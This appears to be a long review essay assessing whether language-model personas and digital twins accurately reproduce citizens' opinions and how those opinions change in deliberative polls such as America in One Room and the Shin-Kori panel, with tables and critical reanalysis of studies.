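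A simulation's accuracy does not settle whether using it wrongs anyone. A classroom simulation that overstates pensioners' support for a new bus route by three points is inaccurate but wrongs nobody. A simulation that predicts tenants' views perfectly may still wrong them if the council uses it to avoid meeting them. Rountree and Gastil caution against using simulated perspectives in place of efforts to engage vulnerable and marginalised communities, and their caution applies however accurate the personas are.

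The objection gives researchers an ethical reason to measure some errors that they might otherwise miss. If a simulation gets support for a policy wrong by 50 percentage points in a group that makes up 4% of the population, but is right about everyone else, the overall figure is off by only two points, which many people would accept. Anyone who cares about equality will also want to see the error for each group.

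Some ethical arguments for simulation assume an accuracy that nobody has shown. One is that a simulated persona can bring a missing perspective into a discussion, but this makes the discussion more inclusive only if the persona actually expresses that perspective. Low and colleagues argue that an agent acting for an absent user lets the user influence decisions in which they would otherwise have had no say, though they add that the ways such agents fail are not yet well understood. According to Flechtner, proposals for digital representatives and simulated citizen deliberation generally assume that agents reason approximately as citizens would.

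These arguments depend on an empirical premise, but the empirical and ethical questions are still separate. The case for a vaccination programme also relies on the results of clinical trials, yet the trials are still empirical work. If an accurate simulation would do a lot of good, that is a reason to try to build one, but it isn't evidence that an existing simulation is accurate. A reader persuaded that accurate simulations would give poor towns the benefits of a citizens' assembly may forget the condition of accuracy and believe that today's simulations already do so.

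### The claim that politics cannot be simulated

*Politics Cannot be Simulated* is an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists interested in philosophy. Its argument is about the purpose of civic life, although its title sounds like a prediction about how closely simulations can match human deliberation. The essay contrasts modern democracies, which mainly aggregate citizens' preferences into decisions, with an older tradition that sees civic life as a way of forming citizens, who become better at governing themselves by doing it. Its main example is ancient Athens, which filled its Council of Five Hundred by lot each year although a few professional administrators could have decided things faster. It also cites Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy in the 1830s. He thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong,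 but valued them because they taught jurors to take responsibility.

Cosmos Institute argues that people develop as citizens by sharing responsibility for consequences with others whose lives are tied to theirs, and that no AI system, however carefully designed, can give them this experience. No experiment could refute this, because it is a claim about what politics is. Even if a model predicted every juror's remarks and every verdict, the claim would stand, since nobody would have served on a jury. It gives a reason why even an accurate simulation might not replace human deliberation, but no reason to doubt that a simulation could be accurate. People who think an assembly exists to give good advice can reject the claim and regard the members' growth as a welcome side effect.

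The essay makes the testable claim that people who have practised forming and revising their views with their peers judge political questions better than people whose preferences a model has collected. The essay's own history of Athens gives some reason to doubt this, since it includes the Assembly's vote to slaughter the population of Mytilene.

Flechtner's position is almost the reverse. His claim is about the fidelity of current systems, although he writes that simulated democratic deliberation differs from the real thing "not in fidelity but in kind", which sounds like a claim about what deliberation is. He relies on measurements, mainly the finding that groups of agents start with about a third of the diversity of human groups and do not converge as people do. Such results can change. In his small pilot, personas based on real survey answers raised the starting diversity above the human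 level, though the group's reasoning still did not improve as human groups' reasoning does. He also leaves his conclusion open to revision if developers train models differently.

The common remark that agents have nothing at stake can also be read both ways. It may mean that talk without consequences for the speakers is not deliberation, in which case no transcript could settle the question. Or it may mean that agents will give up a position more easily than people who have something to lose, which researchers can check by comparing agents with such people.

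### What the separation means for research

Ethical approval of a study or a use does not validate a simulation. An institutional review board, which checks research for risks to the people involved, approved the protocol of *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, and the study's published outputs contain no names or record identifiers. These precautions protect the people in the data but do not show whether the agents behave like them, and in this study the agents did not match the panel's final result. Similarly, a council's lawyers can approve the use of a simulation as one source of advice without establishing that the advice resembles what residents would say.

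Showing that a simulation is accurate doesn't by itself justify using it. If a simulation came within two points of the final vote in each of twenty citizens' assemblies, that would be impressive evidence that it predicts votes accurately. But a government that wanted to abolish its assemblies on that basis would still have to answer Lafont's objection and explain what residents would get in place of taking part. A survey showing that the public was content with the change wouldn't be enough either. Lafont discusses a study of whether citizens see minipublic members as people like themselves, and points out that the legitimacy of expecting citizens to defer depends on the quality of the arguments, not on these perceptions.

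Keeping the questions separate can also save researchers work. If a use would be wrong even with a perfect simulation, researchers don't need to validate a simulation for it. Where errors would do little harm, as in the teacher's demonstration, a full comparison with a human assembly would take far more work than the exercise justifies. The evidence matters most for uses that people would accept if the simulation were accurate but not otherwise, such as giving a council a forecast of what its residents would think after deliberating.

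## Whether simulated participants hold the opinions of the people they stand for

To forecast what its residents would think after deliberating, a council needs simulated residents who start with roughly the same views as the real ones. This match, called static fidelity, is the easiest kind of accuracy to check, because a researcher can ask persona agents the questions from an existing survey and compare their answers with those of the human respondents. It has four parts: the overall share of people who hold an opinion, the differences between groups, the variation within a group, and each individual's opinion.

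A simulation can get the first right and the other three wrong. Suppose eight residents say whether they want a cycle lane on the high street, and a simulation answers on their behalf:

| Resident | Home | Real answer | Simulated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tenant | Yes | No |
| Ben | Tenant | Yes | No |
| Carla | Tenant | Yes | No |
| Dev | Tenant | No | No |
| Eve | Owner | Yes | Yes |
| Finn | Owner | No | Yes |
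| Grace | Owner | No | Yes |
| Hugo | Owner | No | Yes |

In both columns, half of the residents want the lane, but the simulation reverses which group favours it. Most real tenants want it and most real owners don't, with one dissenter in each group. In the simulation, all the owners want it and none of the tenants do. The simulated answer matches the real one only for Dev and Eve, which is worse than tossing a coin for each resident would do on average.

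The headline figure doesn't reveal the other errors, but they matter a great deal in a deliberation because they determine who disagrees with whom. For example, four simulated tenants deliberating together would have nothing to argue about.

If a simulation matched every individual's opinion, the other three parts would follow, but matching most of them guarantees much less. For example, if 60% of people say yes to a question, a model that answers yes for everyone is right about 60% of them but estimates support at 100%.

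### Early hopes and doubts

When Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples, they argued that a language model does not have a single bias. It contains many, one for each kind of person whose writing it learned from, and a suitable profile can call up the right one. They used the term algorithmic fidelity for how accurately a model reproduces the links between ideas, attitudes and social background found in human groups. Their method estimates the overall share in favour of something as

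P(yes) = Σ P(yes | background) × P,

where the sum runs over all the backgrounds in the population. A representative survey supplies the second factor, so the proportions of, say, older men and younger women are correct by construction. The model has to supply the first, and everything depends on its getting that right.

In three studies of American politics, GPT-3 reproduced human patterns well enough that Argyle and colleagues recommended using silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects. But they said that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific person.

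In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put American survey questions to language models, first without a profile and then with instructions to answer as a member of a demographic group. The spread of the models' answers did not match that of demographic groups. In another study, political scientists gave ChatGPT the profiles of real American survey respondents. The average feelings it reported towards social groups were fairly close to the human averages, but its answers varied less than people's did. The links between background and opinion were also often wrong, and sometimes the reverse of the real ones.

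These results concern models that are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what a current model can do.

### A test with 640 Korean personas

Jang and colleagues ran a much more recent test with models including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. They took 640 profiles of invented Koreans from a public collection, four for every combination of sex, age band, education and region. Each profile included demographic details and a short life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, four on the environment and four on the low birth rate. The human answers came from two national surveys with about 3,000 respondents each.

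GPT-6-sol's personas were far from the public on most questions. All of them preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, as did 61% of the human respondents. On housing, 98% of the personas wanted looser income limits for home loans, compared with 53% of people. Across demographic groups and questions, the average gap between the persona share and the human share was 29 percentage points, and no group's average was below 21. Guessing an even split on all eight questions would have been off by only about nine points on average, because the human shares ranged from 51% to 70%.

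The personas did no better at reproducing differences between groups. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons in which the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another. The personas got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. Many of the human differences were small, and some may have been sampling noise that no simulation should be expected to reproduce. But in the 39 comparisons where the human gap exceeded five points, the personas did slightly worse, with 14 right and 19 reversed. For instance, personas aged 60 and over were the age group least in favour of stronger penalties to protect the environment, whereas survey respondents of that age were more in favour than those under 30.

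To measure variation within groups, Jang and colleagues gave the personas three of the environmental questions in their original form, which asks respondents to pick a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two human respondents of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair of options between 4% and 8% of the time, while two personas matched in the same way did so 46% to 47% of the time. Jang and colleagues cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who warned that language models standing in for human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten the differences within them. A simulated assembly with the right number of older women from each region may therefore contain only a few distinct opinions among them.

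### Whether a different setup would help

Jang and colleagues checked whether the personas needed more detail and whether the two-position questions were unfair to them. With no persona, GPT-6-sol's average gap on the eight questions was 41 points, and telling it only that it was a Korean citizen reduced this to 39. Adding four demographic attributes reduced the gap to 30. The life stories left it at 31, so they didn't make the opinions more accurate. This isn't very surprising, since the stories were invented and contained no information about what any real person thinks.

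Changing the question format also made little difference to the gap. It stayed between 29 and 32 points when the personas could choose a neutral option or when the two positions carried labels, and rose to 36 when personas rated each position separately. On the seven questions that allow a comparison, the gap was 31 points with the original questionnaire and 29 with the two-position version. Sampling the answers more randomly did not reduce the gap either.

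The answers themselves did change with the format, though, sometimes drastically. When asked to choose between two kinds of climate technology, 12% of GPT-6-sol's personas put renewable energy ahead of recycling and waste management, compared with 94% when they were given the original list of options. The human figure was 51%, so the personas were about 40 points too low with two options and about 40 points too high with the original list. This makes it hard to say what opinion the personas held before any discussion began.

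Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, object to closed questions in general. They argue that fixed options suppress minority views and unexpected reasons that a model would express in free text. In a catalogue of 53 simulations, they found only 11 with any open-text component. Jang and colleagues' personas had more options in the original questionnaire but still had to pick from a list.

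Market research offers some evidence for this objection. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method, developed by PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive, in which a model answers in free text and software converts the text to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability in ranking products by purchase intent, and it produced a realistic spread of ratings. However, a model can rank products by average appeal without capturing how tenants differ from owners, or how one tenant differs from another. And a deliberative poll asks its human participants closed questions, so agents that can't answer such questions as people do are of limited use for predicting its results.

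The simulation also failed outside the Korean setting. When Jang and colleagues gave 256 American personas five Pew Research Center questions in English, GPT-6-sol's average gap was 33 points. On the Korean questions, all six models they tested had gaps of 23 to 31 points, and none got the direction of group differences right in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons. GPT-6-sol did no better than the older GPT-4.1-mini. All six models ran with their reasoning mode off, and several were small and cheap, so stronger ones might have done better.

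Other tests have found smaller errors on some questions. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports that G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight compared simulated American respondents with real ones on approval of Donald Trump and voting intentions for Congress. The models missed the overall figures by 4 to 23 points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, though it reached 15 for Black respondents and 30 for Pacific Islanders. These errors may have been smaller than the Korean ones because models' training text contains so much about what Americans think of Trump. If so, a simulation will tend to be least accurate on the local or unfamiliar questions for which a council has no polls.

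Results also vary by country. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was about zero until the researcher told the model which country each respondent lived in. It then rose to 0.52, with large differences between questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a rarely studied national population, and the model's samples still diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

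### Agents built from what people have said about themselves

A better reply to the Korean results is that demographics could not have been enough, as Leike recognised when he proposed written statements instead. Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of real Shin-Kori respondents, but each record supplied only five attributes, so their study does not test what richer data could do.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, provide the most favourable evidence. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also completed surveys, including the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers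 gave a language model different parts of each person's record and had it predict the answers they had held back. In the latest version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the results for 150 GSS questions were as follows:

| What the prediction used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
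| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Even with a strong model, demographic personas were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The richer records closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of demographic personas and the consistency of people's own answers.

They also improved the other parts of static fidelity. The simulated answers had 70% of the spread of the human answers with demographics alone, and 87% with interviews and surveys combined. The demographic agents' attitudes followed ideology far too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 for the human participants. The combined records reduced this to 0.38, so the simulated participants' attitudes were still somewhat more ideologically consistent than those of the real ones.

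Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers, which can make a result sound better than it is. Park and colleagues' best agents score 92% on that measure, but simply giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%.

Agents built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans, scored 88% on this measure in the dataset's original test. Such agents are often called digital twins because each represents a specific person. The test did not compare them with demographic personas, which turned out to be an important omission. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article, and had each person's twin answer the same questions.

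The twins averaged 0.748 on a scale where 1 means that the twin gave exactly the person's answer. Personas with only demographic details scored 0.746, an insignificant difference, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were slightly better at distinguishing between people. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of their humans, compared with 0.15 for demographic personas, though the twins' correlation was lower on political questions. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers the same model gave with no profile than to the answers of the people they represented. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins estimated the sample's average answer about as accurately as a survey of ten people would.

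Richer records may have helped much more in one study than in the other because interviews contain information that questionnaires miss. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) suggests this explanation, noting that agents built from long interviews have outperformed demographic personas while twins built from survey answers have not. But in Park and colleagues' latest results, agents built from survey answers did as well as those built from interviews.

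The questions are a more likely explanation. The GSS asks about religion, family, work and trust in institutions, which people had already discussed in the interview or answered related questions about. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially with the agents' information, but they estimate that the interviews still contain the answers to about one in ten GSS questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues used many situations that participants had not seen before. The two studies also used different models, but Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement.

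If this explanation is right, the results for new situations are more relevant to many minipublics, because their members often face an issue they have hardly thought about. A twin may have information showing that its human distrusts large companies, but little that helps predict that person's view on where to store nuclear waste. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes the related point that successfully predicting answers a researcher has held back does not establish how much future measurement of people the twins could replace.

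Participants in Park and colleagues' study also played economic games for real money, deciding, for instance, how much to give away or contribute to a common pot. Richer records did not improve predictions of these choices, and no agents predicted them better than the sample average did. An agent that correctly predicts what a person says about fairness may still be wrong about what she would give up for it, and this matters in a deliberation that has to end in a compromise.

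Digital twins of citizens have had some success in predicting policy choices. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In the experiment, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. He trained several models on the choices of half of the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the rest from their demographics and political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models mostly did better than a rule that assigns left-wing voters all of Lula's proposals and right-wing voters all of Bolsonaro's. They were also 65% to 77% accurate on choices between two proposals by the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict.

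These twins were based on less information about their humans than the name suggests, because none used its own human's past choices. Unlike Jang and colleagues' personas, they relied on models trained on other people's answers to the same questions. This can be very useful for estimating the opinions of a whole group. Gudiño-Rosero could account for about 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity using a random 5% of the volunteers, and about 75% when he added predictions for others. However, all six models were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a degree, even after he balanced the training data.

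The models in the Brazilian study are old, and the volunteers did not represent the country. But together with Park and colleagues' findings, the results suggest that simulated opinions become more accurate when a researcher first collects real opinions on related matters. This adds to the cost of simulation, but Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, which is cheap compared with an assembly, and the same records could be used for many topics. They also found that a random fifth of each interview was enough to get most of the gain in accuracy. Still, somebody has to recruit a representative group of residents and ask them about themselves, so a town that has never surveyed anyone could not get such a simulation within minutes.

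### Whether wrong opinions can still show how opinions change

Personas that overstate support for a policy might still show whether a briefing would raise or lower it, just as a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high still measures a two-kilo loss correctly.

Experiments on persuasion and judgment give this idea some support. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites work by Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. Adjusted for measurement error, its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the average effects. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran with people and agents, the simulated effects also correlated strongly with the human ones (0.92 for the agents with the fullest records).

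However, the agents got the sizes of the effects badly wrong. Agents with only demographic profiles exaggerated them by a median factor of 8.2, and those with the fullest records by 4.9. In one experiment, the human effect was close to zero, but demographic agents and agents built from survey answers showed significant effects in opposite directions. An official could perhaps use such agents to guess which of several briefings would influence people most, but not to learn how much any of them would influence people or whether a weak one would have any effect.

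Deliberation adds two difficulties that a simple experiment doesn't have. The first is that support near 0% or 100% has little room to move in one direction. If all the personas start in favour of a policy, as they did with flexible work, any instability in their answers will look like falling support, which a reader might mistake for the moderating effect of discussion.

The other difficulty is that starting opinions affect the discussion. On housing, the Korean public was split 53 to 47. If a researcher drew groups of six at random from that public, about 97 in 100 would include both sides. GPT-6-sol's personas were split 98 to 2, so only about 11 groups in 100 would contain any disagreement. In the other 89, nobody would start with a reason to make the opposing case, so the simulation could not show how people respond to hearing it from another participant.

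A designer can get around this by assigning starting positions in the proportions found by a survey. The simulation then has the right number of opponents, but only because the designer already knew how many there should be. It remains uncertain whether the arguments that persuade real opponents would also persuade an agent told to oppose the policy.

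## Whether simulated opinions change as real participants' opinions did

Suppose a designer takes a simulation's starting opinions from a survey, so that 60 of 100 agents oppose a bypass, as 60 of 100 residents do. The residents read a briefing, discuss it for a weekend and end with 50 opposed. The agents read the same briefing and end with 75 opposed. The simulation has static fidelity, because its starting opinions match the residents', but it lacks dynamic fidelity, because its opinions changed differently. A researcher can only discover this by surveying both groups before and after the deliberation.

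There is some reason to expect models to be worse at predicting how opinions change than at predicting the opinions people already hold. A model can draw on a huge number of statements by and about Republicans to predict what a typical Republican thinks about immigration. But it has to work out how a balanced briefing would change that person's view, because far less of its training text records the same people's views before and after they learn something.

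Researchers usually measure change as the later answer minus the earlier one. If someone's support for a policy goes from 6 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the change is −1. Researchers then average the changes over the group, which can be misleading because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### America in One Room

The human data for the most direct test come from America in One Room, a deliberative poll in which 526 registered voters met in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. The survey organisation NORC recruited them from around the United States. It also recruited a control group of 844 people, who answered much the same questions but received no briefing and did not meet. The participants received printed arguments for and against 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They alternated between small groups of about 13,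 which stayed together throughout, and plenary sessions in which experts answered the groups' questions.

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats chose the answer at one extreme of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans chose the answer at the other, and most of each party leaned towards its own end. After the weekend the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and the change was statistically significant on 19 of those, according to Stanford News (2021). Participants also felt much less hostile towards the other party.

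Fishkin and colleagues say some of these results surprised them, since much earlier research would have predicted the opposite. That makes the event a demanding test for a simulation, because a model that has learned the common belief that political argument hardens partisans' views will predict opinion change in the wrong direction.

### Five models read the briefing

Wali and Tayyab wrote a persona for each of the 526 participants from 13 attributes, including party, age, race, education, income and state. They used 72 of the poll's 107 questions, leaving out, for example, those that tested knowledge or that participants had answered only once. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions for every persona. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 for every persona, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each answered 20 for 100 personas. They ran the models in December 2025 and January 2026 and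 had them reply with a single number, without reasoning first.

Five of the questions asked how far participants agreed with statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the opposing party. One was that they "just don't know enough". The average changes on these five items were:

| | Average change (0–10 scale) | Wali and Tayyab's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
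| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

After a balanced briefing, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile while people became less so, assuming a lower score means less hostility. Three other models moved in the same direction as people, but five to seven times as far.

The factor of six and a half is much too large, though, because of how Wali and Tayyab averaged the five items. Four are criticisms of the other side, but the fifth is that the other side has good reasons, even if there are better ones against them, so agreeing with it is charitable. People's agreement with this item rose by a full point, which is one of the clearest signs that the weekend made them less hostile, yet the published average counts it as a rise in hostility. With the fifth item reversed, the human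 change is about −0.62 and Gemini's is about −1.31, roughly twice as large. The overshoot of Claude and Llama is probably exaggerated too, because their changes are compared with the same human figure. GPT-5.1 still changes in the opposite direction from people after the correction, by about +0.53.

GPT-5.1's answers on one item illustrate why both groups need to be surveyed before and after the briefing. People's average agreement that the other side "just don't know enough" hardly changed, from 5.97 to 5.96, while the personas' average rose from 4.75 to 6.03. A researcher who surveyed both groups only after the briefing would have called this an excellent match.

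GPT-5.1 did better on the 47 policy proposals. It moved in the wrong direction on 12 of them, and its average change was within 0.04 points of the human average. But its individual answers changed much less than people's did. About one in seven human answers changed by five points or more, while almost none of GPT-5.1's did.

DeepSeek's results show even more clearly that similar averages can hide different individual changes. Its average change on the hostility items was closer to the published human figure than any other model's, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Yet 97% of its answers changed by less than one point, compared with about a quarter of the human answers. Ignoring direction, the human answers changed by an average of 2.09 points, but the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out.

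GPT-5.1 also could not predict which way a given person's answers would move. Wali and Tayyab found that the average persona moved in the opposite direction from its human counterpart on 52.6% of the hostility items where both had moved, about what chance would produce.

### Is the model following a stereotype?

In the control, personas read an irrelevant briefing with articles on topics such as pasta, and GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas both moved by −0.75. GPT-5.1's reversal disappeared without the briefing's political content, so that content made a difference.

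But an article about pasta gives no reason to think better of Democrats or Republicans, so the −0.75 is presumably a side effect of putting a long text before the question. Subtracting it, as a drug trial subtracts the change in the placebo group, leaves shifts of +1.25 for GPT-5.1 and −0.61 for Gemini that are due to the policy content. The published figures therefore understate how much the briefing increased hostility in GPT-5.1's answers, and more than half of Gemini's apparent drop in hostility did not come from the policy content.

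Wali and Tayyab attribute the failures to what they call self-sycophancy. Sycophancy in a language model normally means deferring to the user. Here, the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. If the model stereotypes partisans as despising the other side, political material will cue that stereotype and make its answers more hostile, whatever the material says.

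GPT-5.1's results fit this quite well. Its Democratic, Republican and independent personas all became more hostile, so a bias towards one party can't be the reason. In a further test, the researchers named the party in each statement and left out the independents. GPT-5.1's personas became harsher towards the opposing party (+0.24) and kinder to their own (−1.09) on the same statements, as one would expect from a stereotype of partisans.

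Gemini's results fit poorly with a stereotype of the loyal partisan. When the statements named a party, its personas moved by −0.34 on the opposing party and +0.42 on their own. Wali and Tayyab describe this as favouritism towards one's own party. But four of the five statements are criticisms, so the rise probably means that the personas became more critical of their own party, unless the one charitable statement accounts for all of it. The stereotype predicts that they would become less critical of it.

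Some of the change may also be due to an unclear question. In the main test, neither the persona description nor the question specified who "those people" were. Human participants could tell from the rest of the survey, but the models saw one question at a time and may have got the missing context from the policy briefing. If so, the question was clearer to them after the briefing than before. When the researchers named the opposing party, the change among Gemini's partisan personas shrank from about −1.5 to −0.34, close to the human figure. GPT-5.1's shrank from about +0.4 to +0.24. The phrase makes least sense for independents, who have no opposing party, and GPT-5.1 moved most in that group.

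Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that they can't tell from answers alone whether a model is retrieving a stereotype or following some other association learned in training. That would require examining the model's internal workings. For now, self-sycophancy reasonably describes what GPT-5.1 did on these items, but it is doubtful that it describes what the other models did.

The researchers also tried several fixes. When they added comments from other simulated participants after the briefing, GPT-5.1 moved the wrong way on one of the five items instead of four, and its average change fell from +0.50 to +0.17. The same comments nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot. Asking Gemini to reason step by step corrected the direction on every item but left most of the overshoot, as did describing the persona before the briefing instead of after it. Removing the party label reduced the overshoot by about a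 third. No fix got both the direction and the size of the change right, and a user could not have known in advance which fix would help which model.

### A weekend of discussion against a page of text

The most serious objection to this comparison is that people had a weekend of discussion, while the personas were only given a text. Wali and Tayyab list this among their limitations, but it is a bigger problem than that suggests.

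Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls that separated the components, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. They also say that in a highly partisan setting, information alone is likely to backfire and entrench people's views. If they are right, a persona that has only read a briefing should be compared with people who have done the same. DeepSeek's rigidity might then be fairly accurate, and even GPT-5.1's reversal might have a human counterpart. As evidence against such a reversal in people, Wali and Tayyab cite a 2019 study by Wood and Porter that found essentially no backfire across 52 issues and 10,100 participants, though it concerned factual beliefs, not feelings about a party.

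*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some evidence on how far people's opinions move without a weekend together. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six language models, for about ten minutes on average, about policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room. The average shifts on the proposals correlated with those in the original polls, but not in a control group that chatted about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the chats.

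This suggests that a short text exchange can move people's policy opinions in roughly the same direction as deliberation, but that bringing the parties closer together takes more than that. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers of America in One Room, told Stanford News that participants "began to see one another as human beings". The objection is therefore strongest for the items about the opposing party, on which Wali and Tayyab base their main conclusions, and weaker for policy questions. People who read the America in One Room briefing at home and never met would be a fairer comparison for the personas.

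Even so, the objection can't justify all five models' results. The models received the same briefing, but their simulated opinions on the same items changed by amounts ranging from −1.42 to +0.50. Most of the models must therefore be wrong about how people would respond to the briefing alone.

### The Shin-Kori panel

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* compares a real panel with agents that both read a text and hold a discussion. The panel answered surveys before receiving any information (wave 1), after presentations and study materials (wave 3), and after a three-day session (wave 4). Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from wave-1 records chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent's profile included its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of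 each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds. The researchers ran six models between August and October 2026, so these results are much more recent than those for America in One Room.

The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming construction, out of those who chose a side:

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
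| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's recommendation, although GPT-4.1-mini came close to an even split. Each model differed significantly from the panel at every stage or all but one. After the information stage, Qwen's agents were at 61.4%, close to the panel's 59.3%, but they had fallen 28 points to get there while the panel had risen two, and they kept falling during the discussion.

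In the discussions, three models became more favourable to resuming construction and three became less so, by up to 18 points, while the panel moved by a tenth of a point. In sealed monologues, the final figures differed by at most nine points. The most accurate simulation missed the panel's final share by ten points, compared with 2.2 points for a prediction that the panel's first answers would not change.

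When Jang and colleagues told the agents which side their respondents had taken in wave 1, the final shares came closer to the panel's, and five of the six models produced a majority for resuming. Both results came mostly from agents keeping the side they were given, so the forecast improved for much the same reason that it improves when we assume no change in opinion.

As with America in One Room, the agents had a thinner experience than the people. The panel's three days included expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators. The agents read summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, which Jang and colleagues wrote for the study. Reading them made five of the six models less favourable to resuming construction. Perhaps the case for halting, which opened with the point that a nuclear accident can't be undone, was more persuasive at that length than the case for resuming,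 and Korean readers would have reacted the same way, but nobody tested this by giving the summaries to people.

The panel's stable total could also hide changes of opinion. If 59 of 100 members favour resuming and 41 favour halting, and 15 people switch in each direction, the total is still 59 to 41, although 30 people have changed their minds. The percentages also leave out undecided members, so they can obscure how many people have come to a decision. If 40 members favour resuming, 30 favour halting and 30 are undecided, the share for resuming is 57%. If 17 of the undecided members then choose resuming and 10 choose halting, the share rises by only two points, to 59%.

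Researchers can't tell from the public data which of these happened in Shin-Kori. The organising committee released individual records for the first wave only. Only totals are available for the later waves, so a researcher can't follow any participant from one survey to the next or check whether an agent changed when its respondent did. A simulation in which nobody changed their mind would have matched the panel's discussion stage almost perfectly, as would one in which a third of the agents switched sides in equal numbers each way. A match on the total would therefore have been weak evidence of dynamic fidelity. The mismatch is stronger evidence against it, because if a simulated total shifts by 18 points while the real one doesn't move, the individual changes can't have been the same.

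### Following individuals after they see what others think

An experiment on belief change allows the comparison that the Shin-Kori data do not. Participants rated their belief in a political statement from 0 to 4. They then saw other people's ratings, could revise their own, and chose whom to follow in the next round. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) built digital twins of 341 of the participants from their demographic details and personality scores. Each twin saw what its human had seen. Each person completed three rounds, on immigration or on oil and fuel, which gave 1,023 comparisons for each of 12 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families.

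The twins changed their ratings more than people did, and individual twins' changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they simulated. Proma and colleagues also measured conformity, as the correlation between a participant's change in rating and the gap between their own rating and the average rating they were shown. This correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for the smallest Llama model.

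The prompt may have encouraged the extra change in opinion. It told the model to consider its neighbours' opinions and then asked for a short rationale "explaining your update", which implies that there would be one. The researchers also set the models to sample their answers more randomly than usual to get more varied responses, and random variation between two ratings looks like a change of belief. Using a neutral prompt and repeating the question without neighbours' opinions would show how much of the extra change was real. The personas had little detail, and Proma and colleagues point out that more detailed ones might do better.

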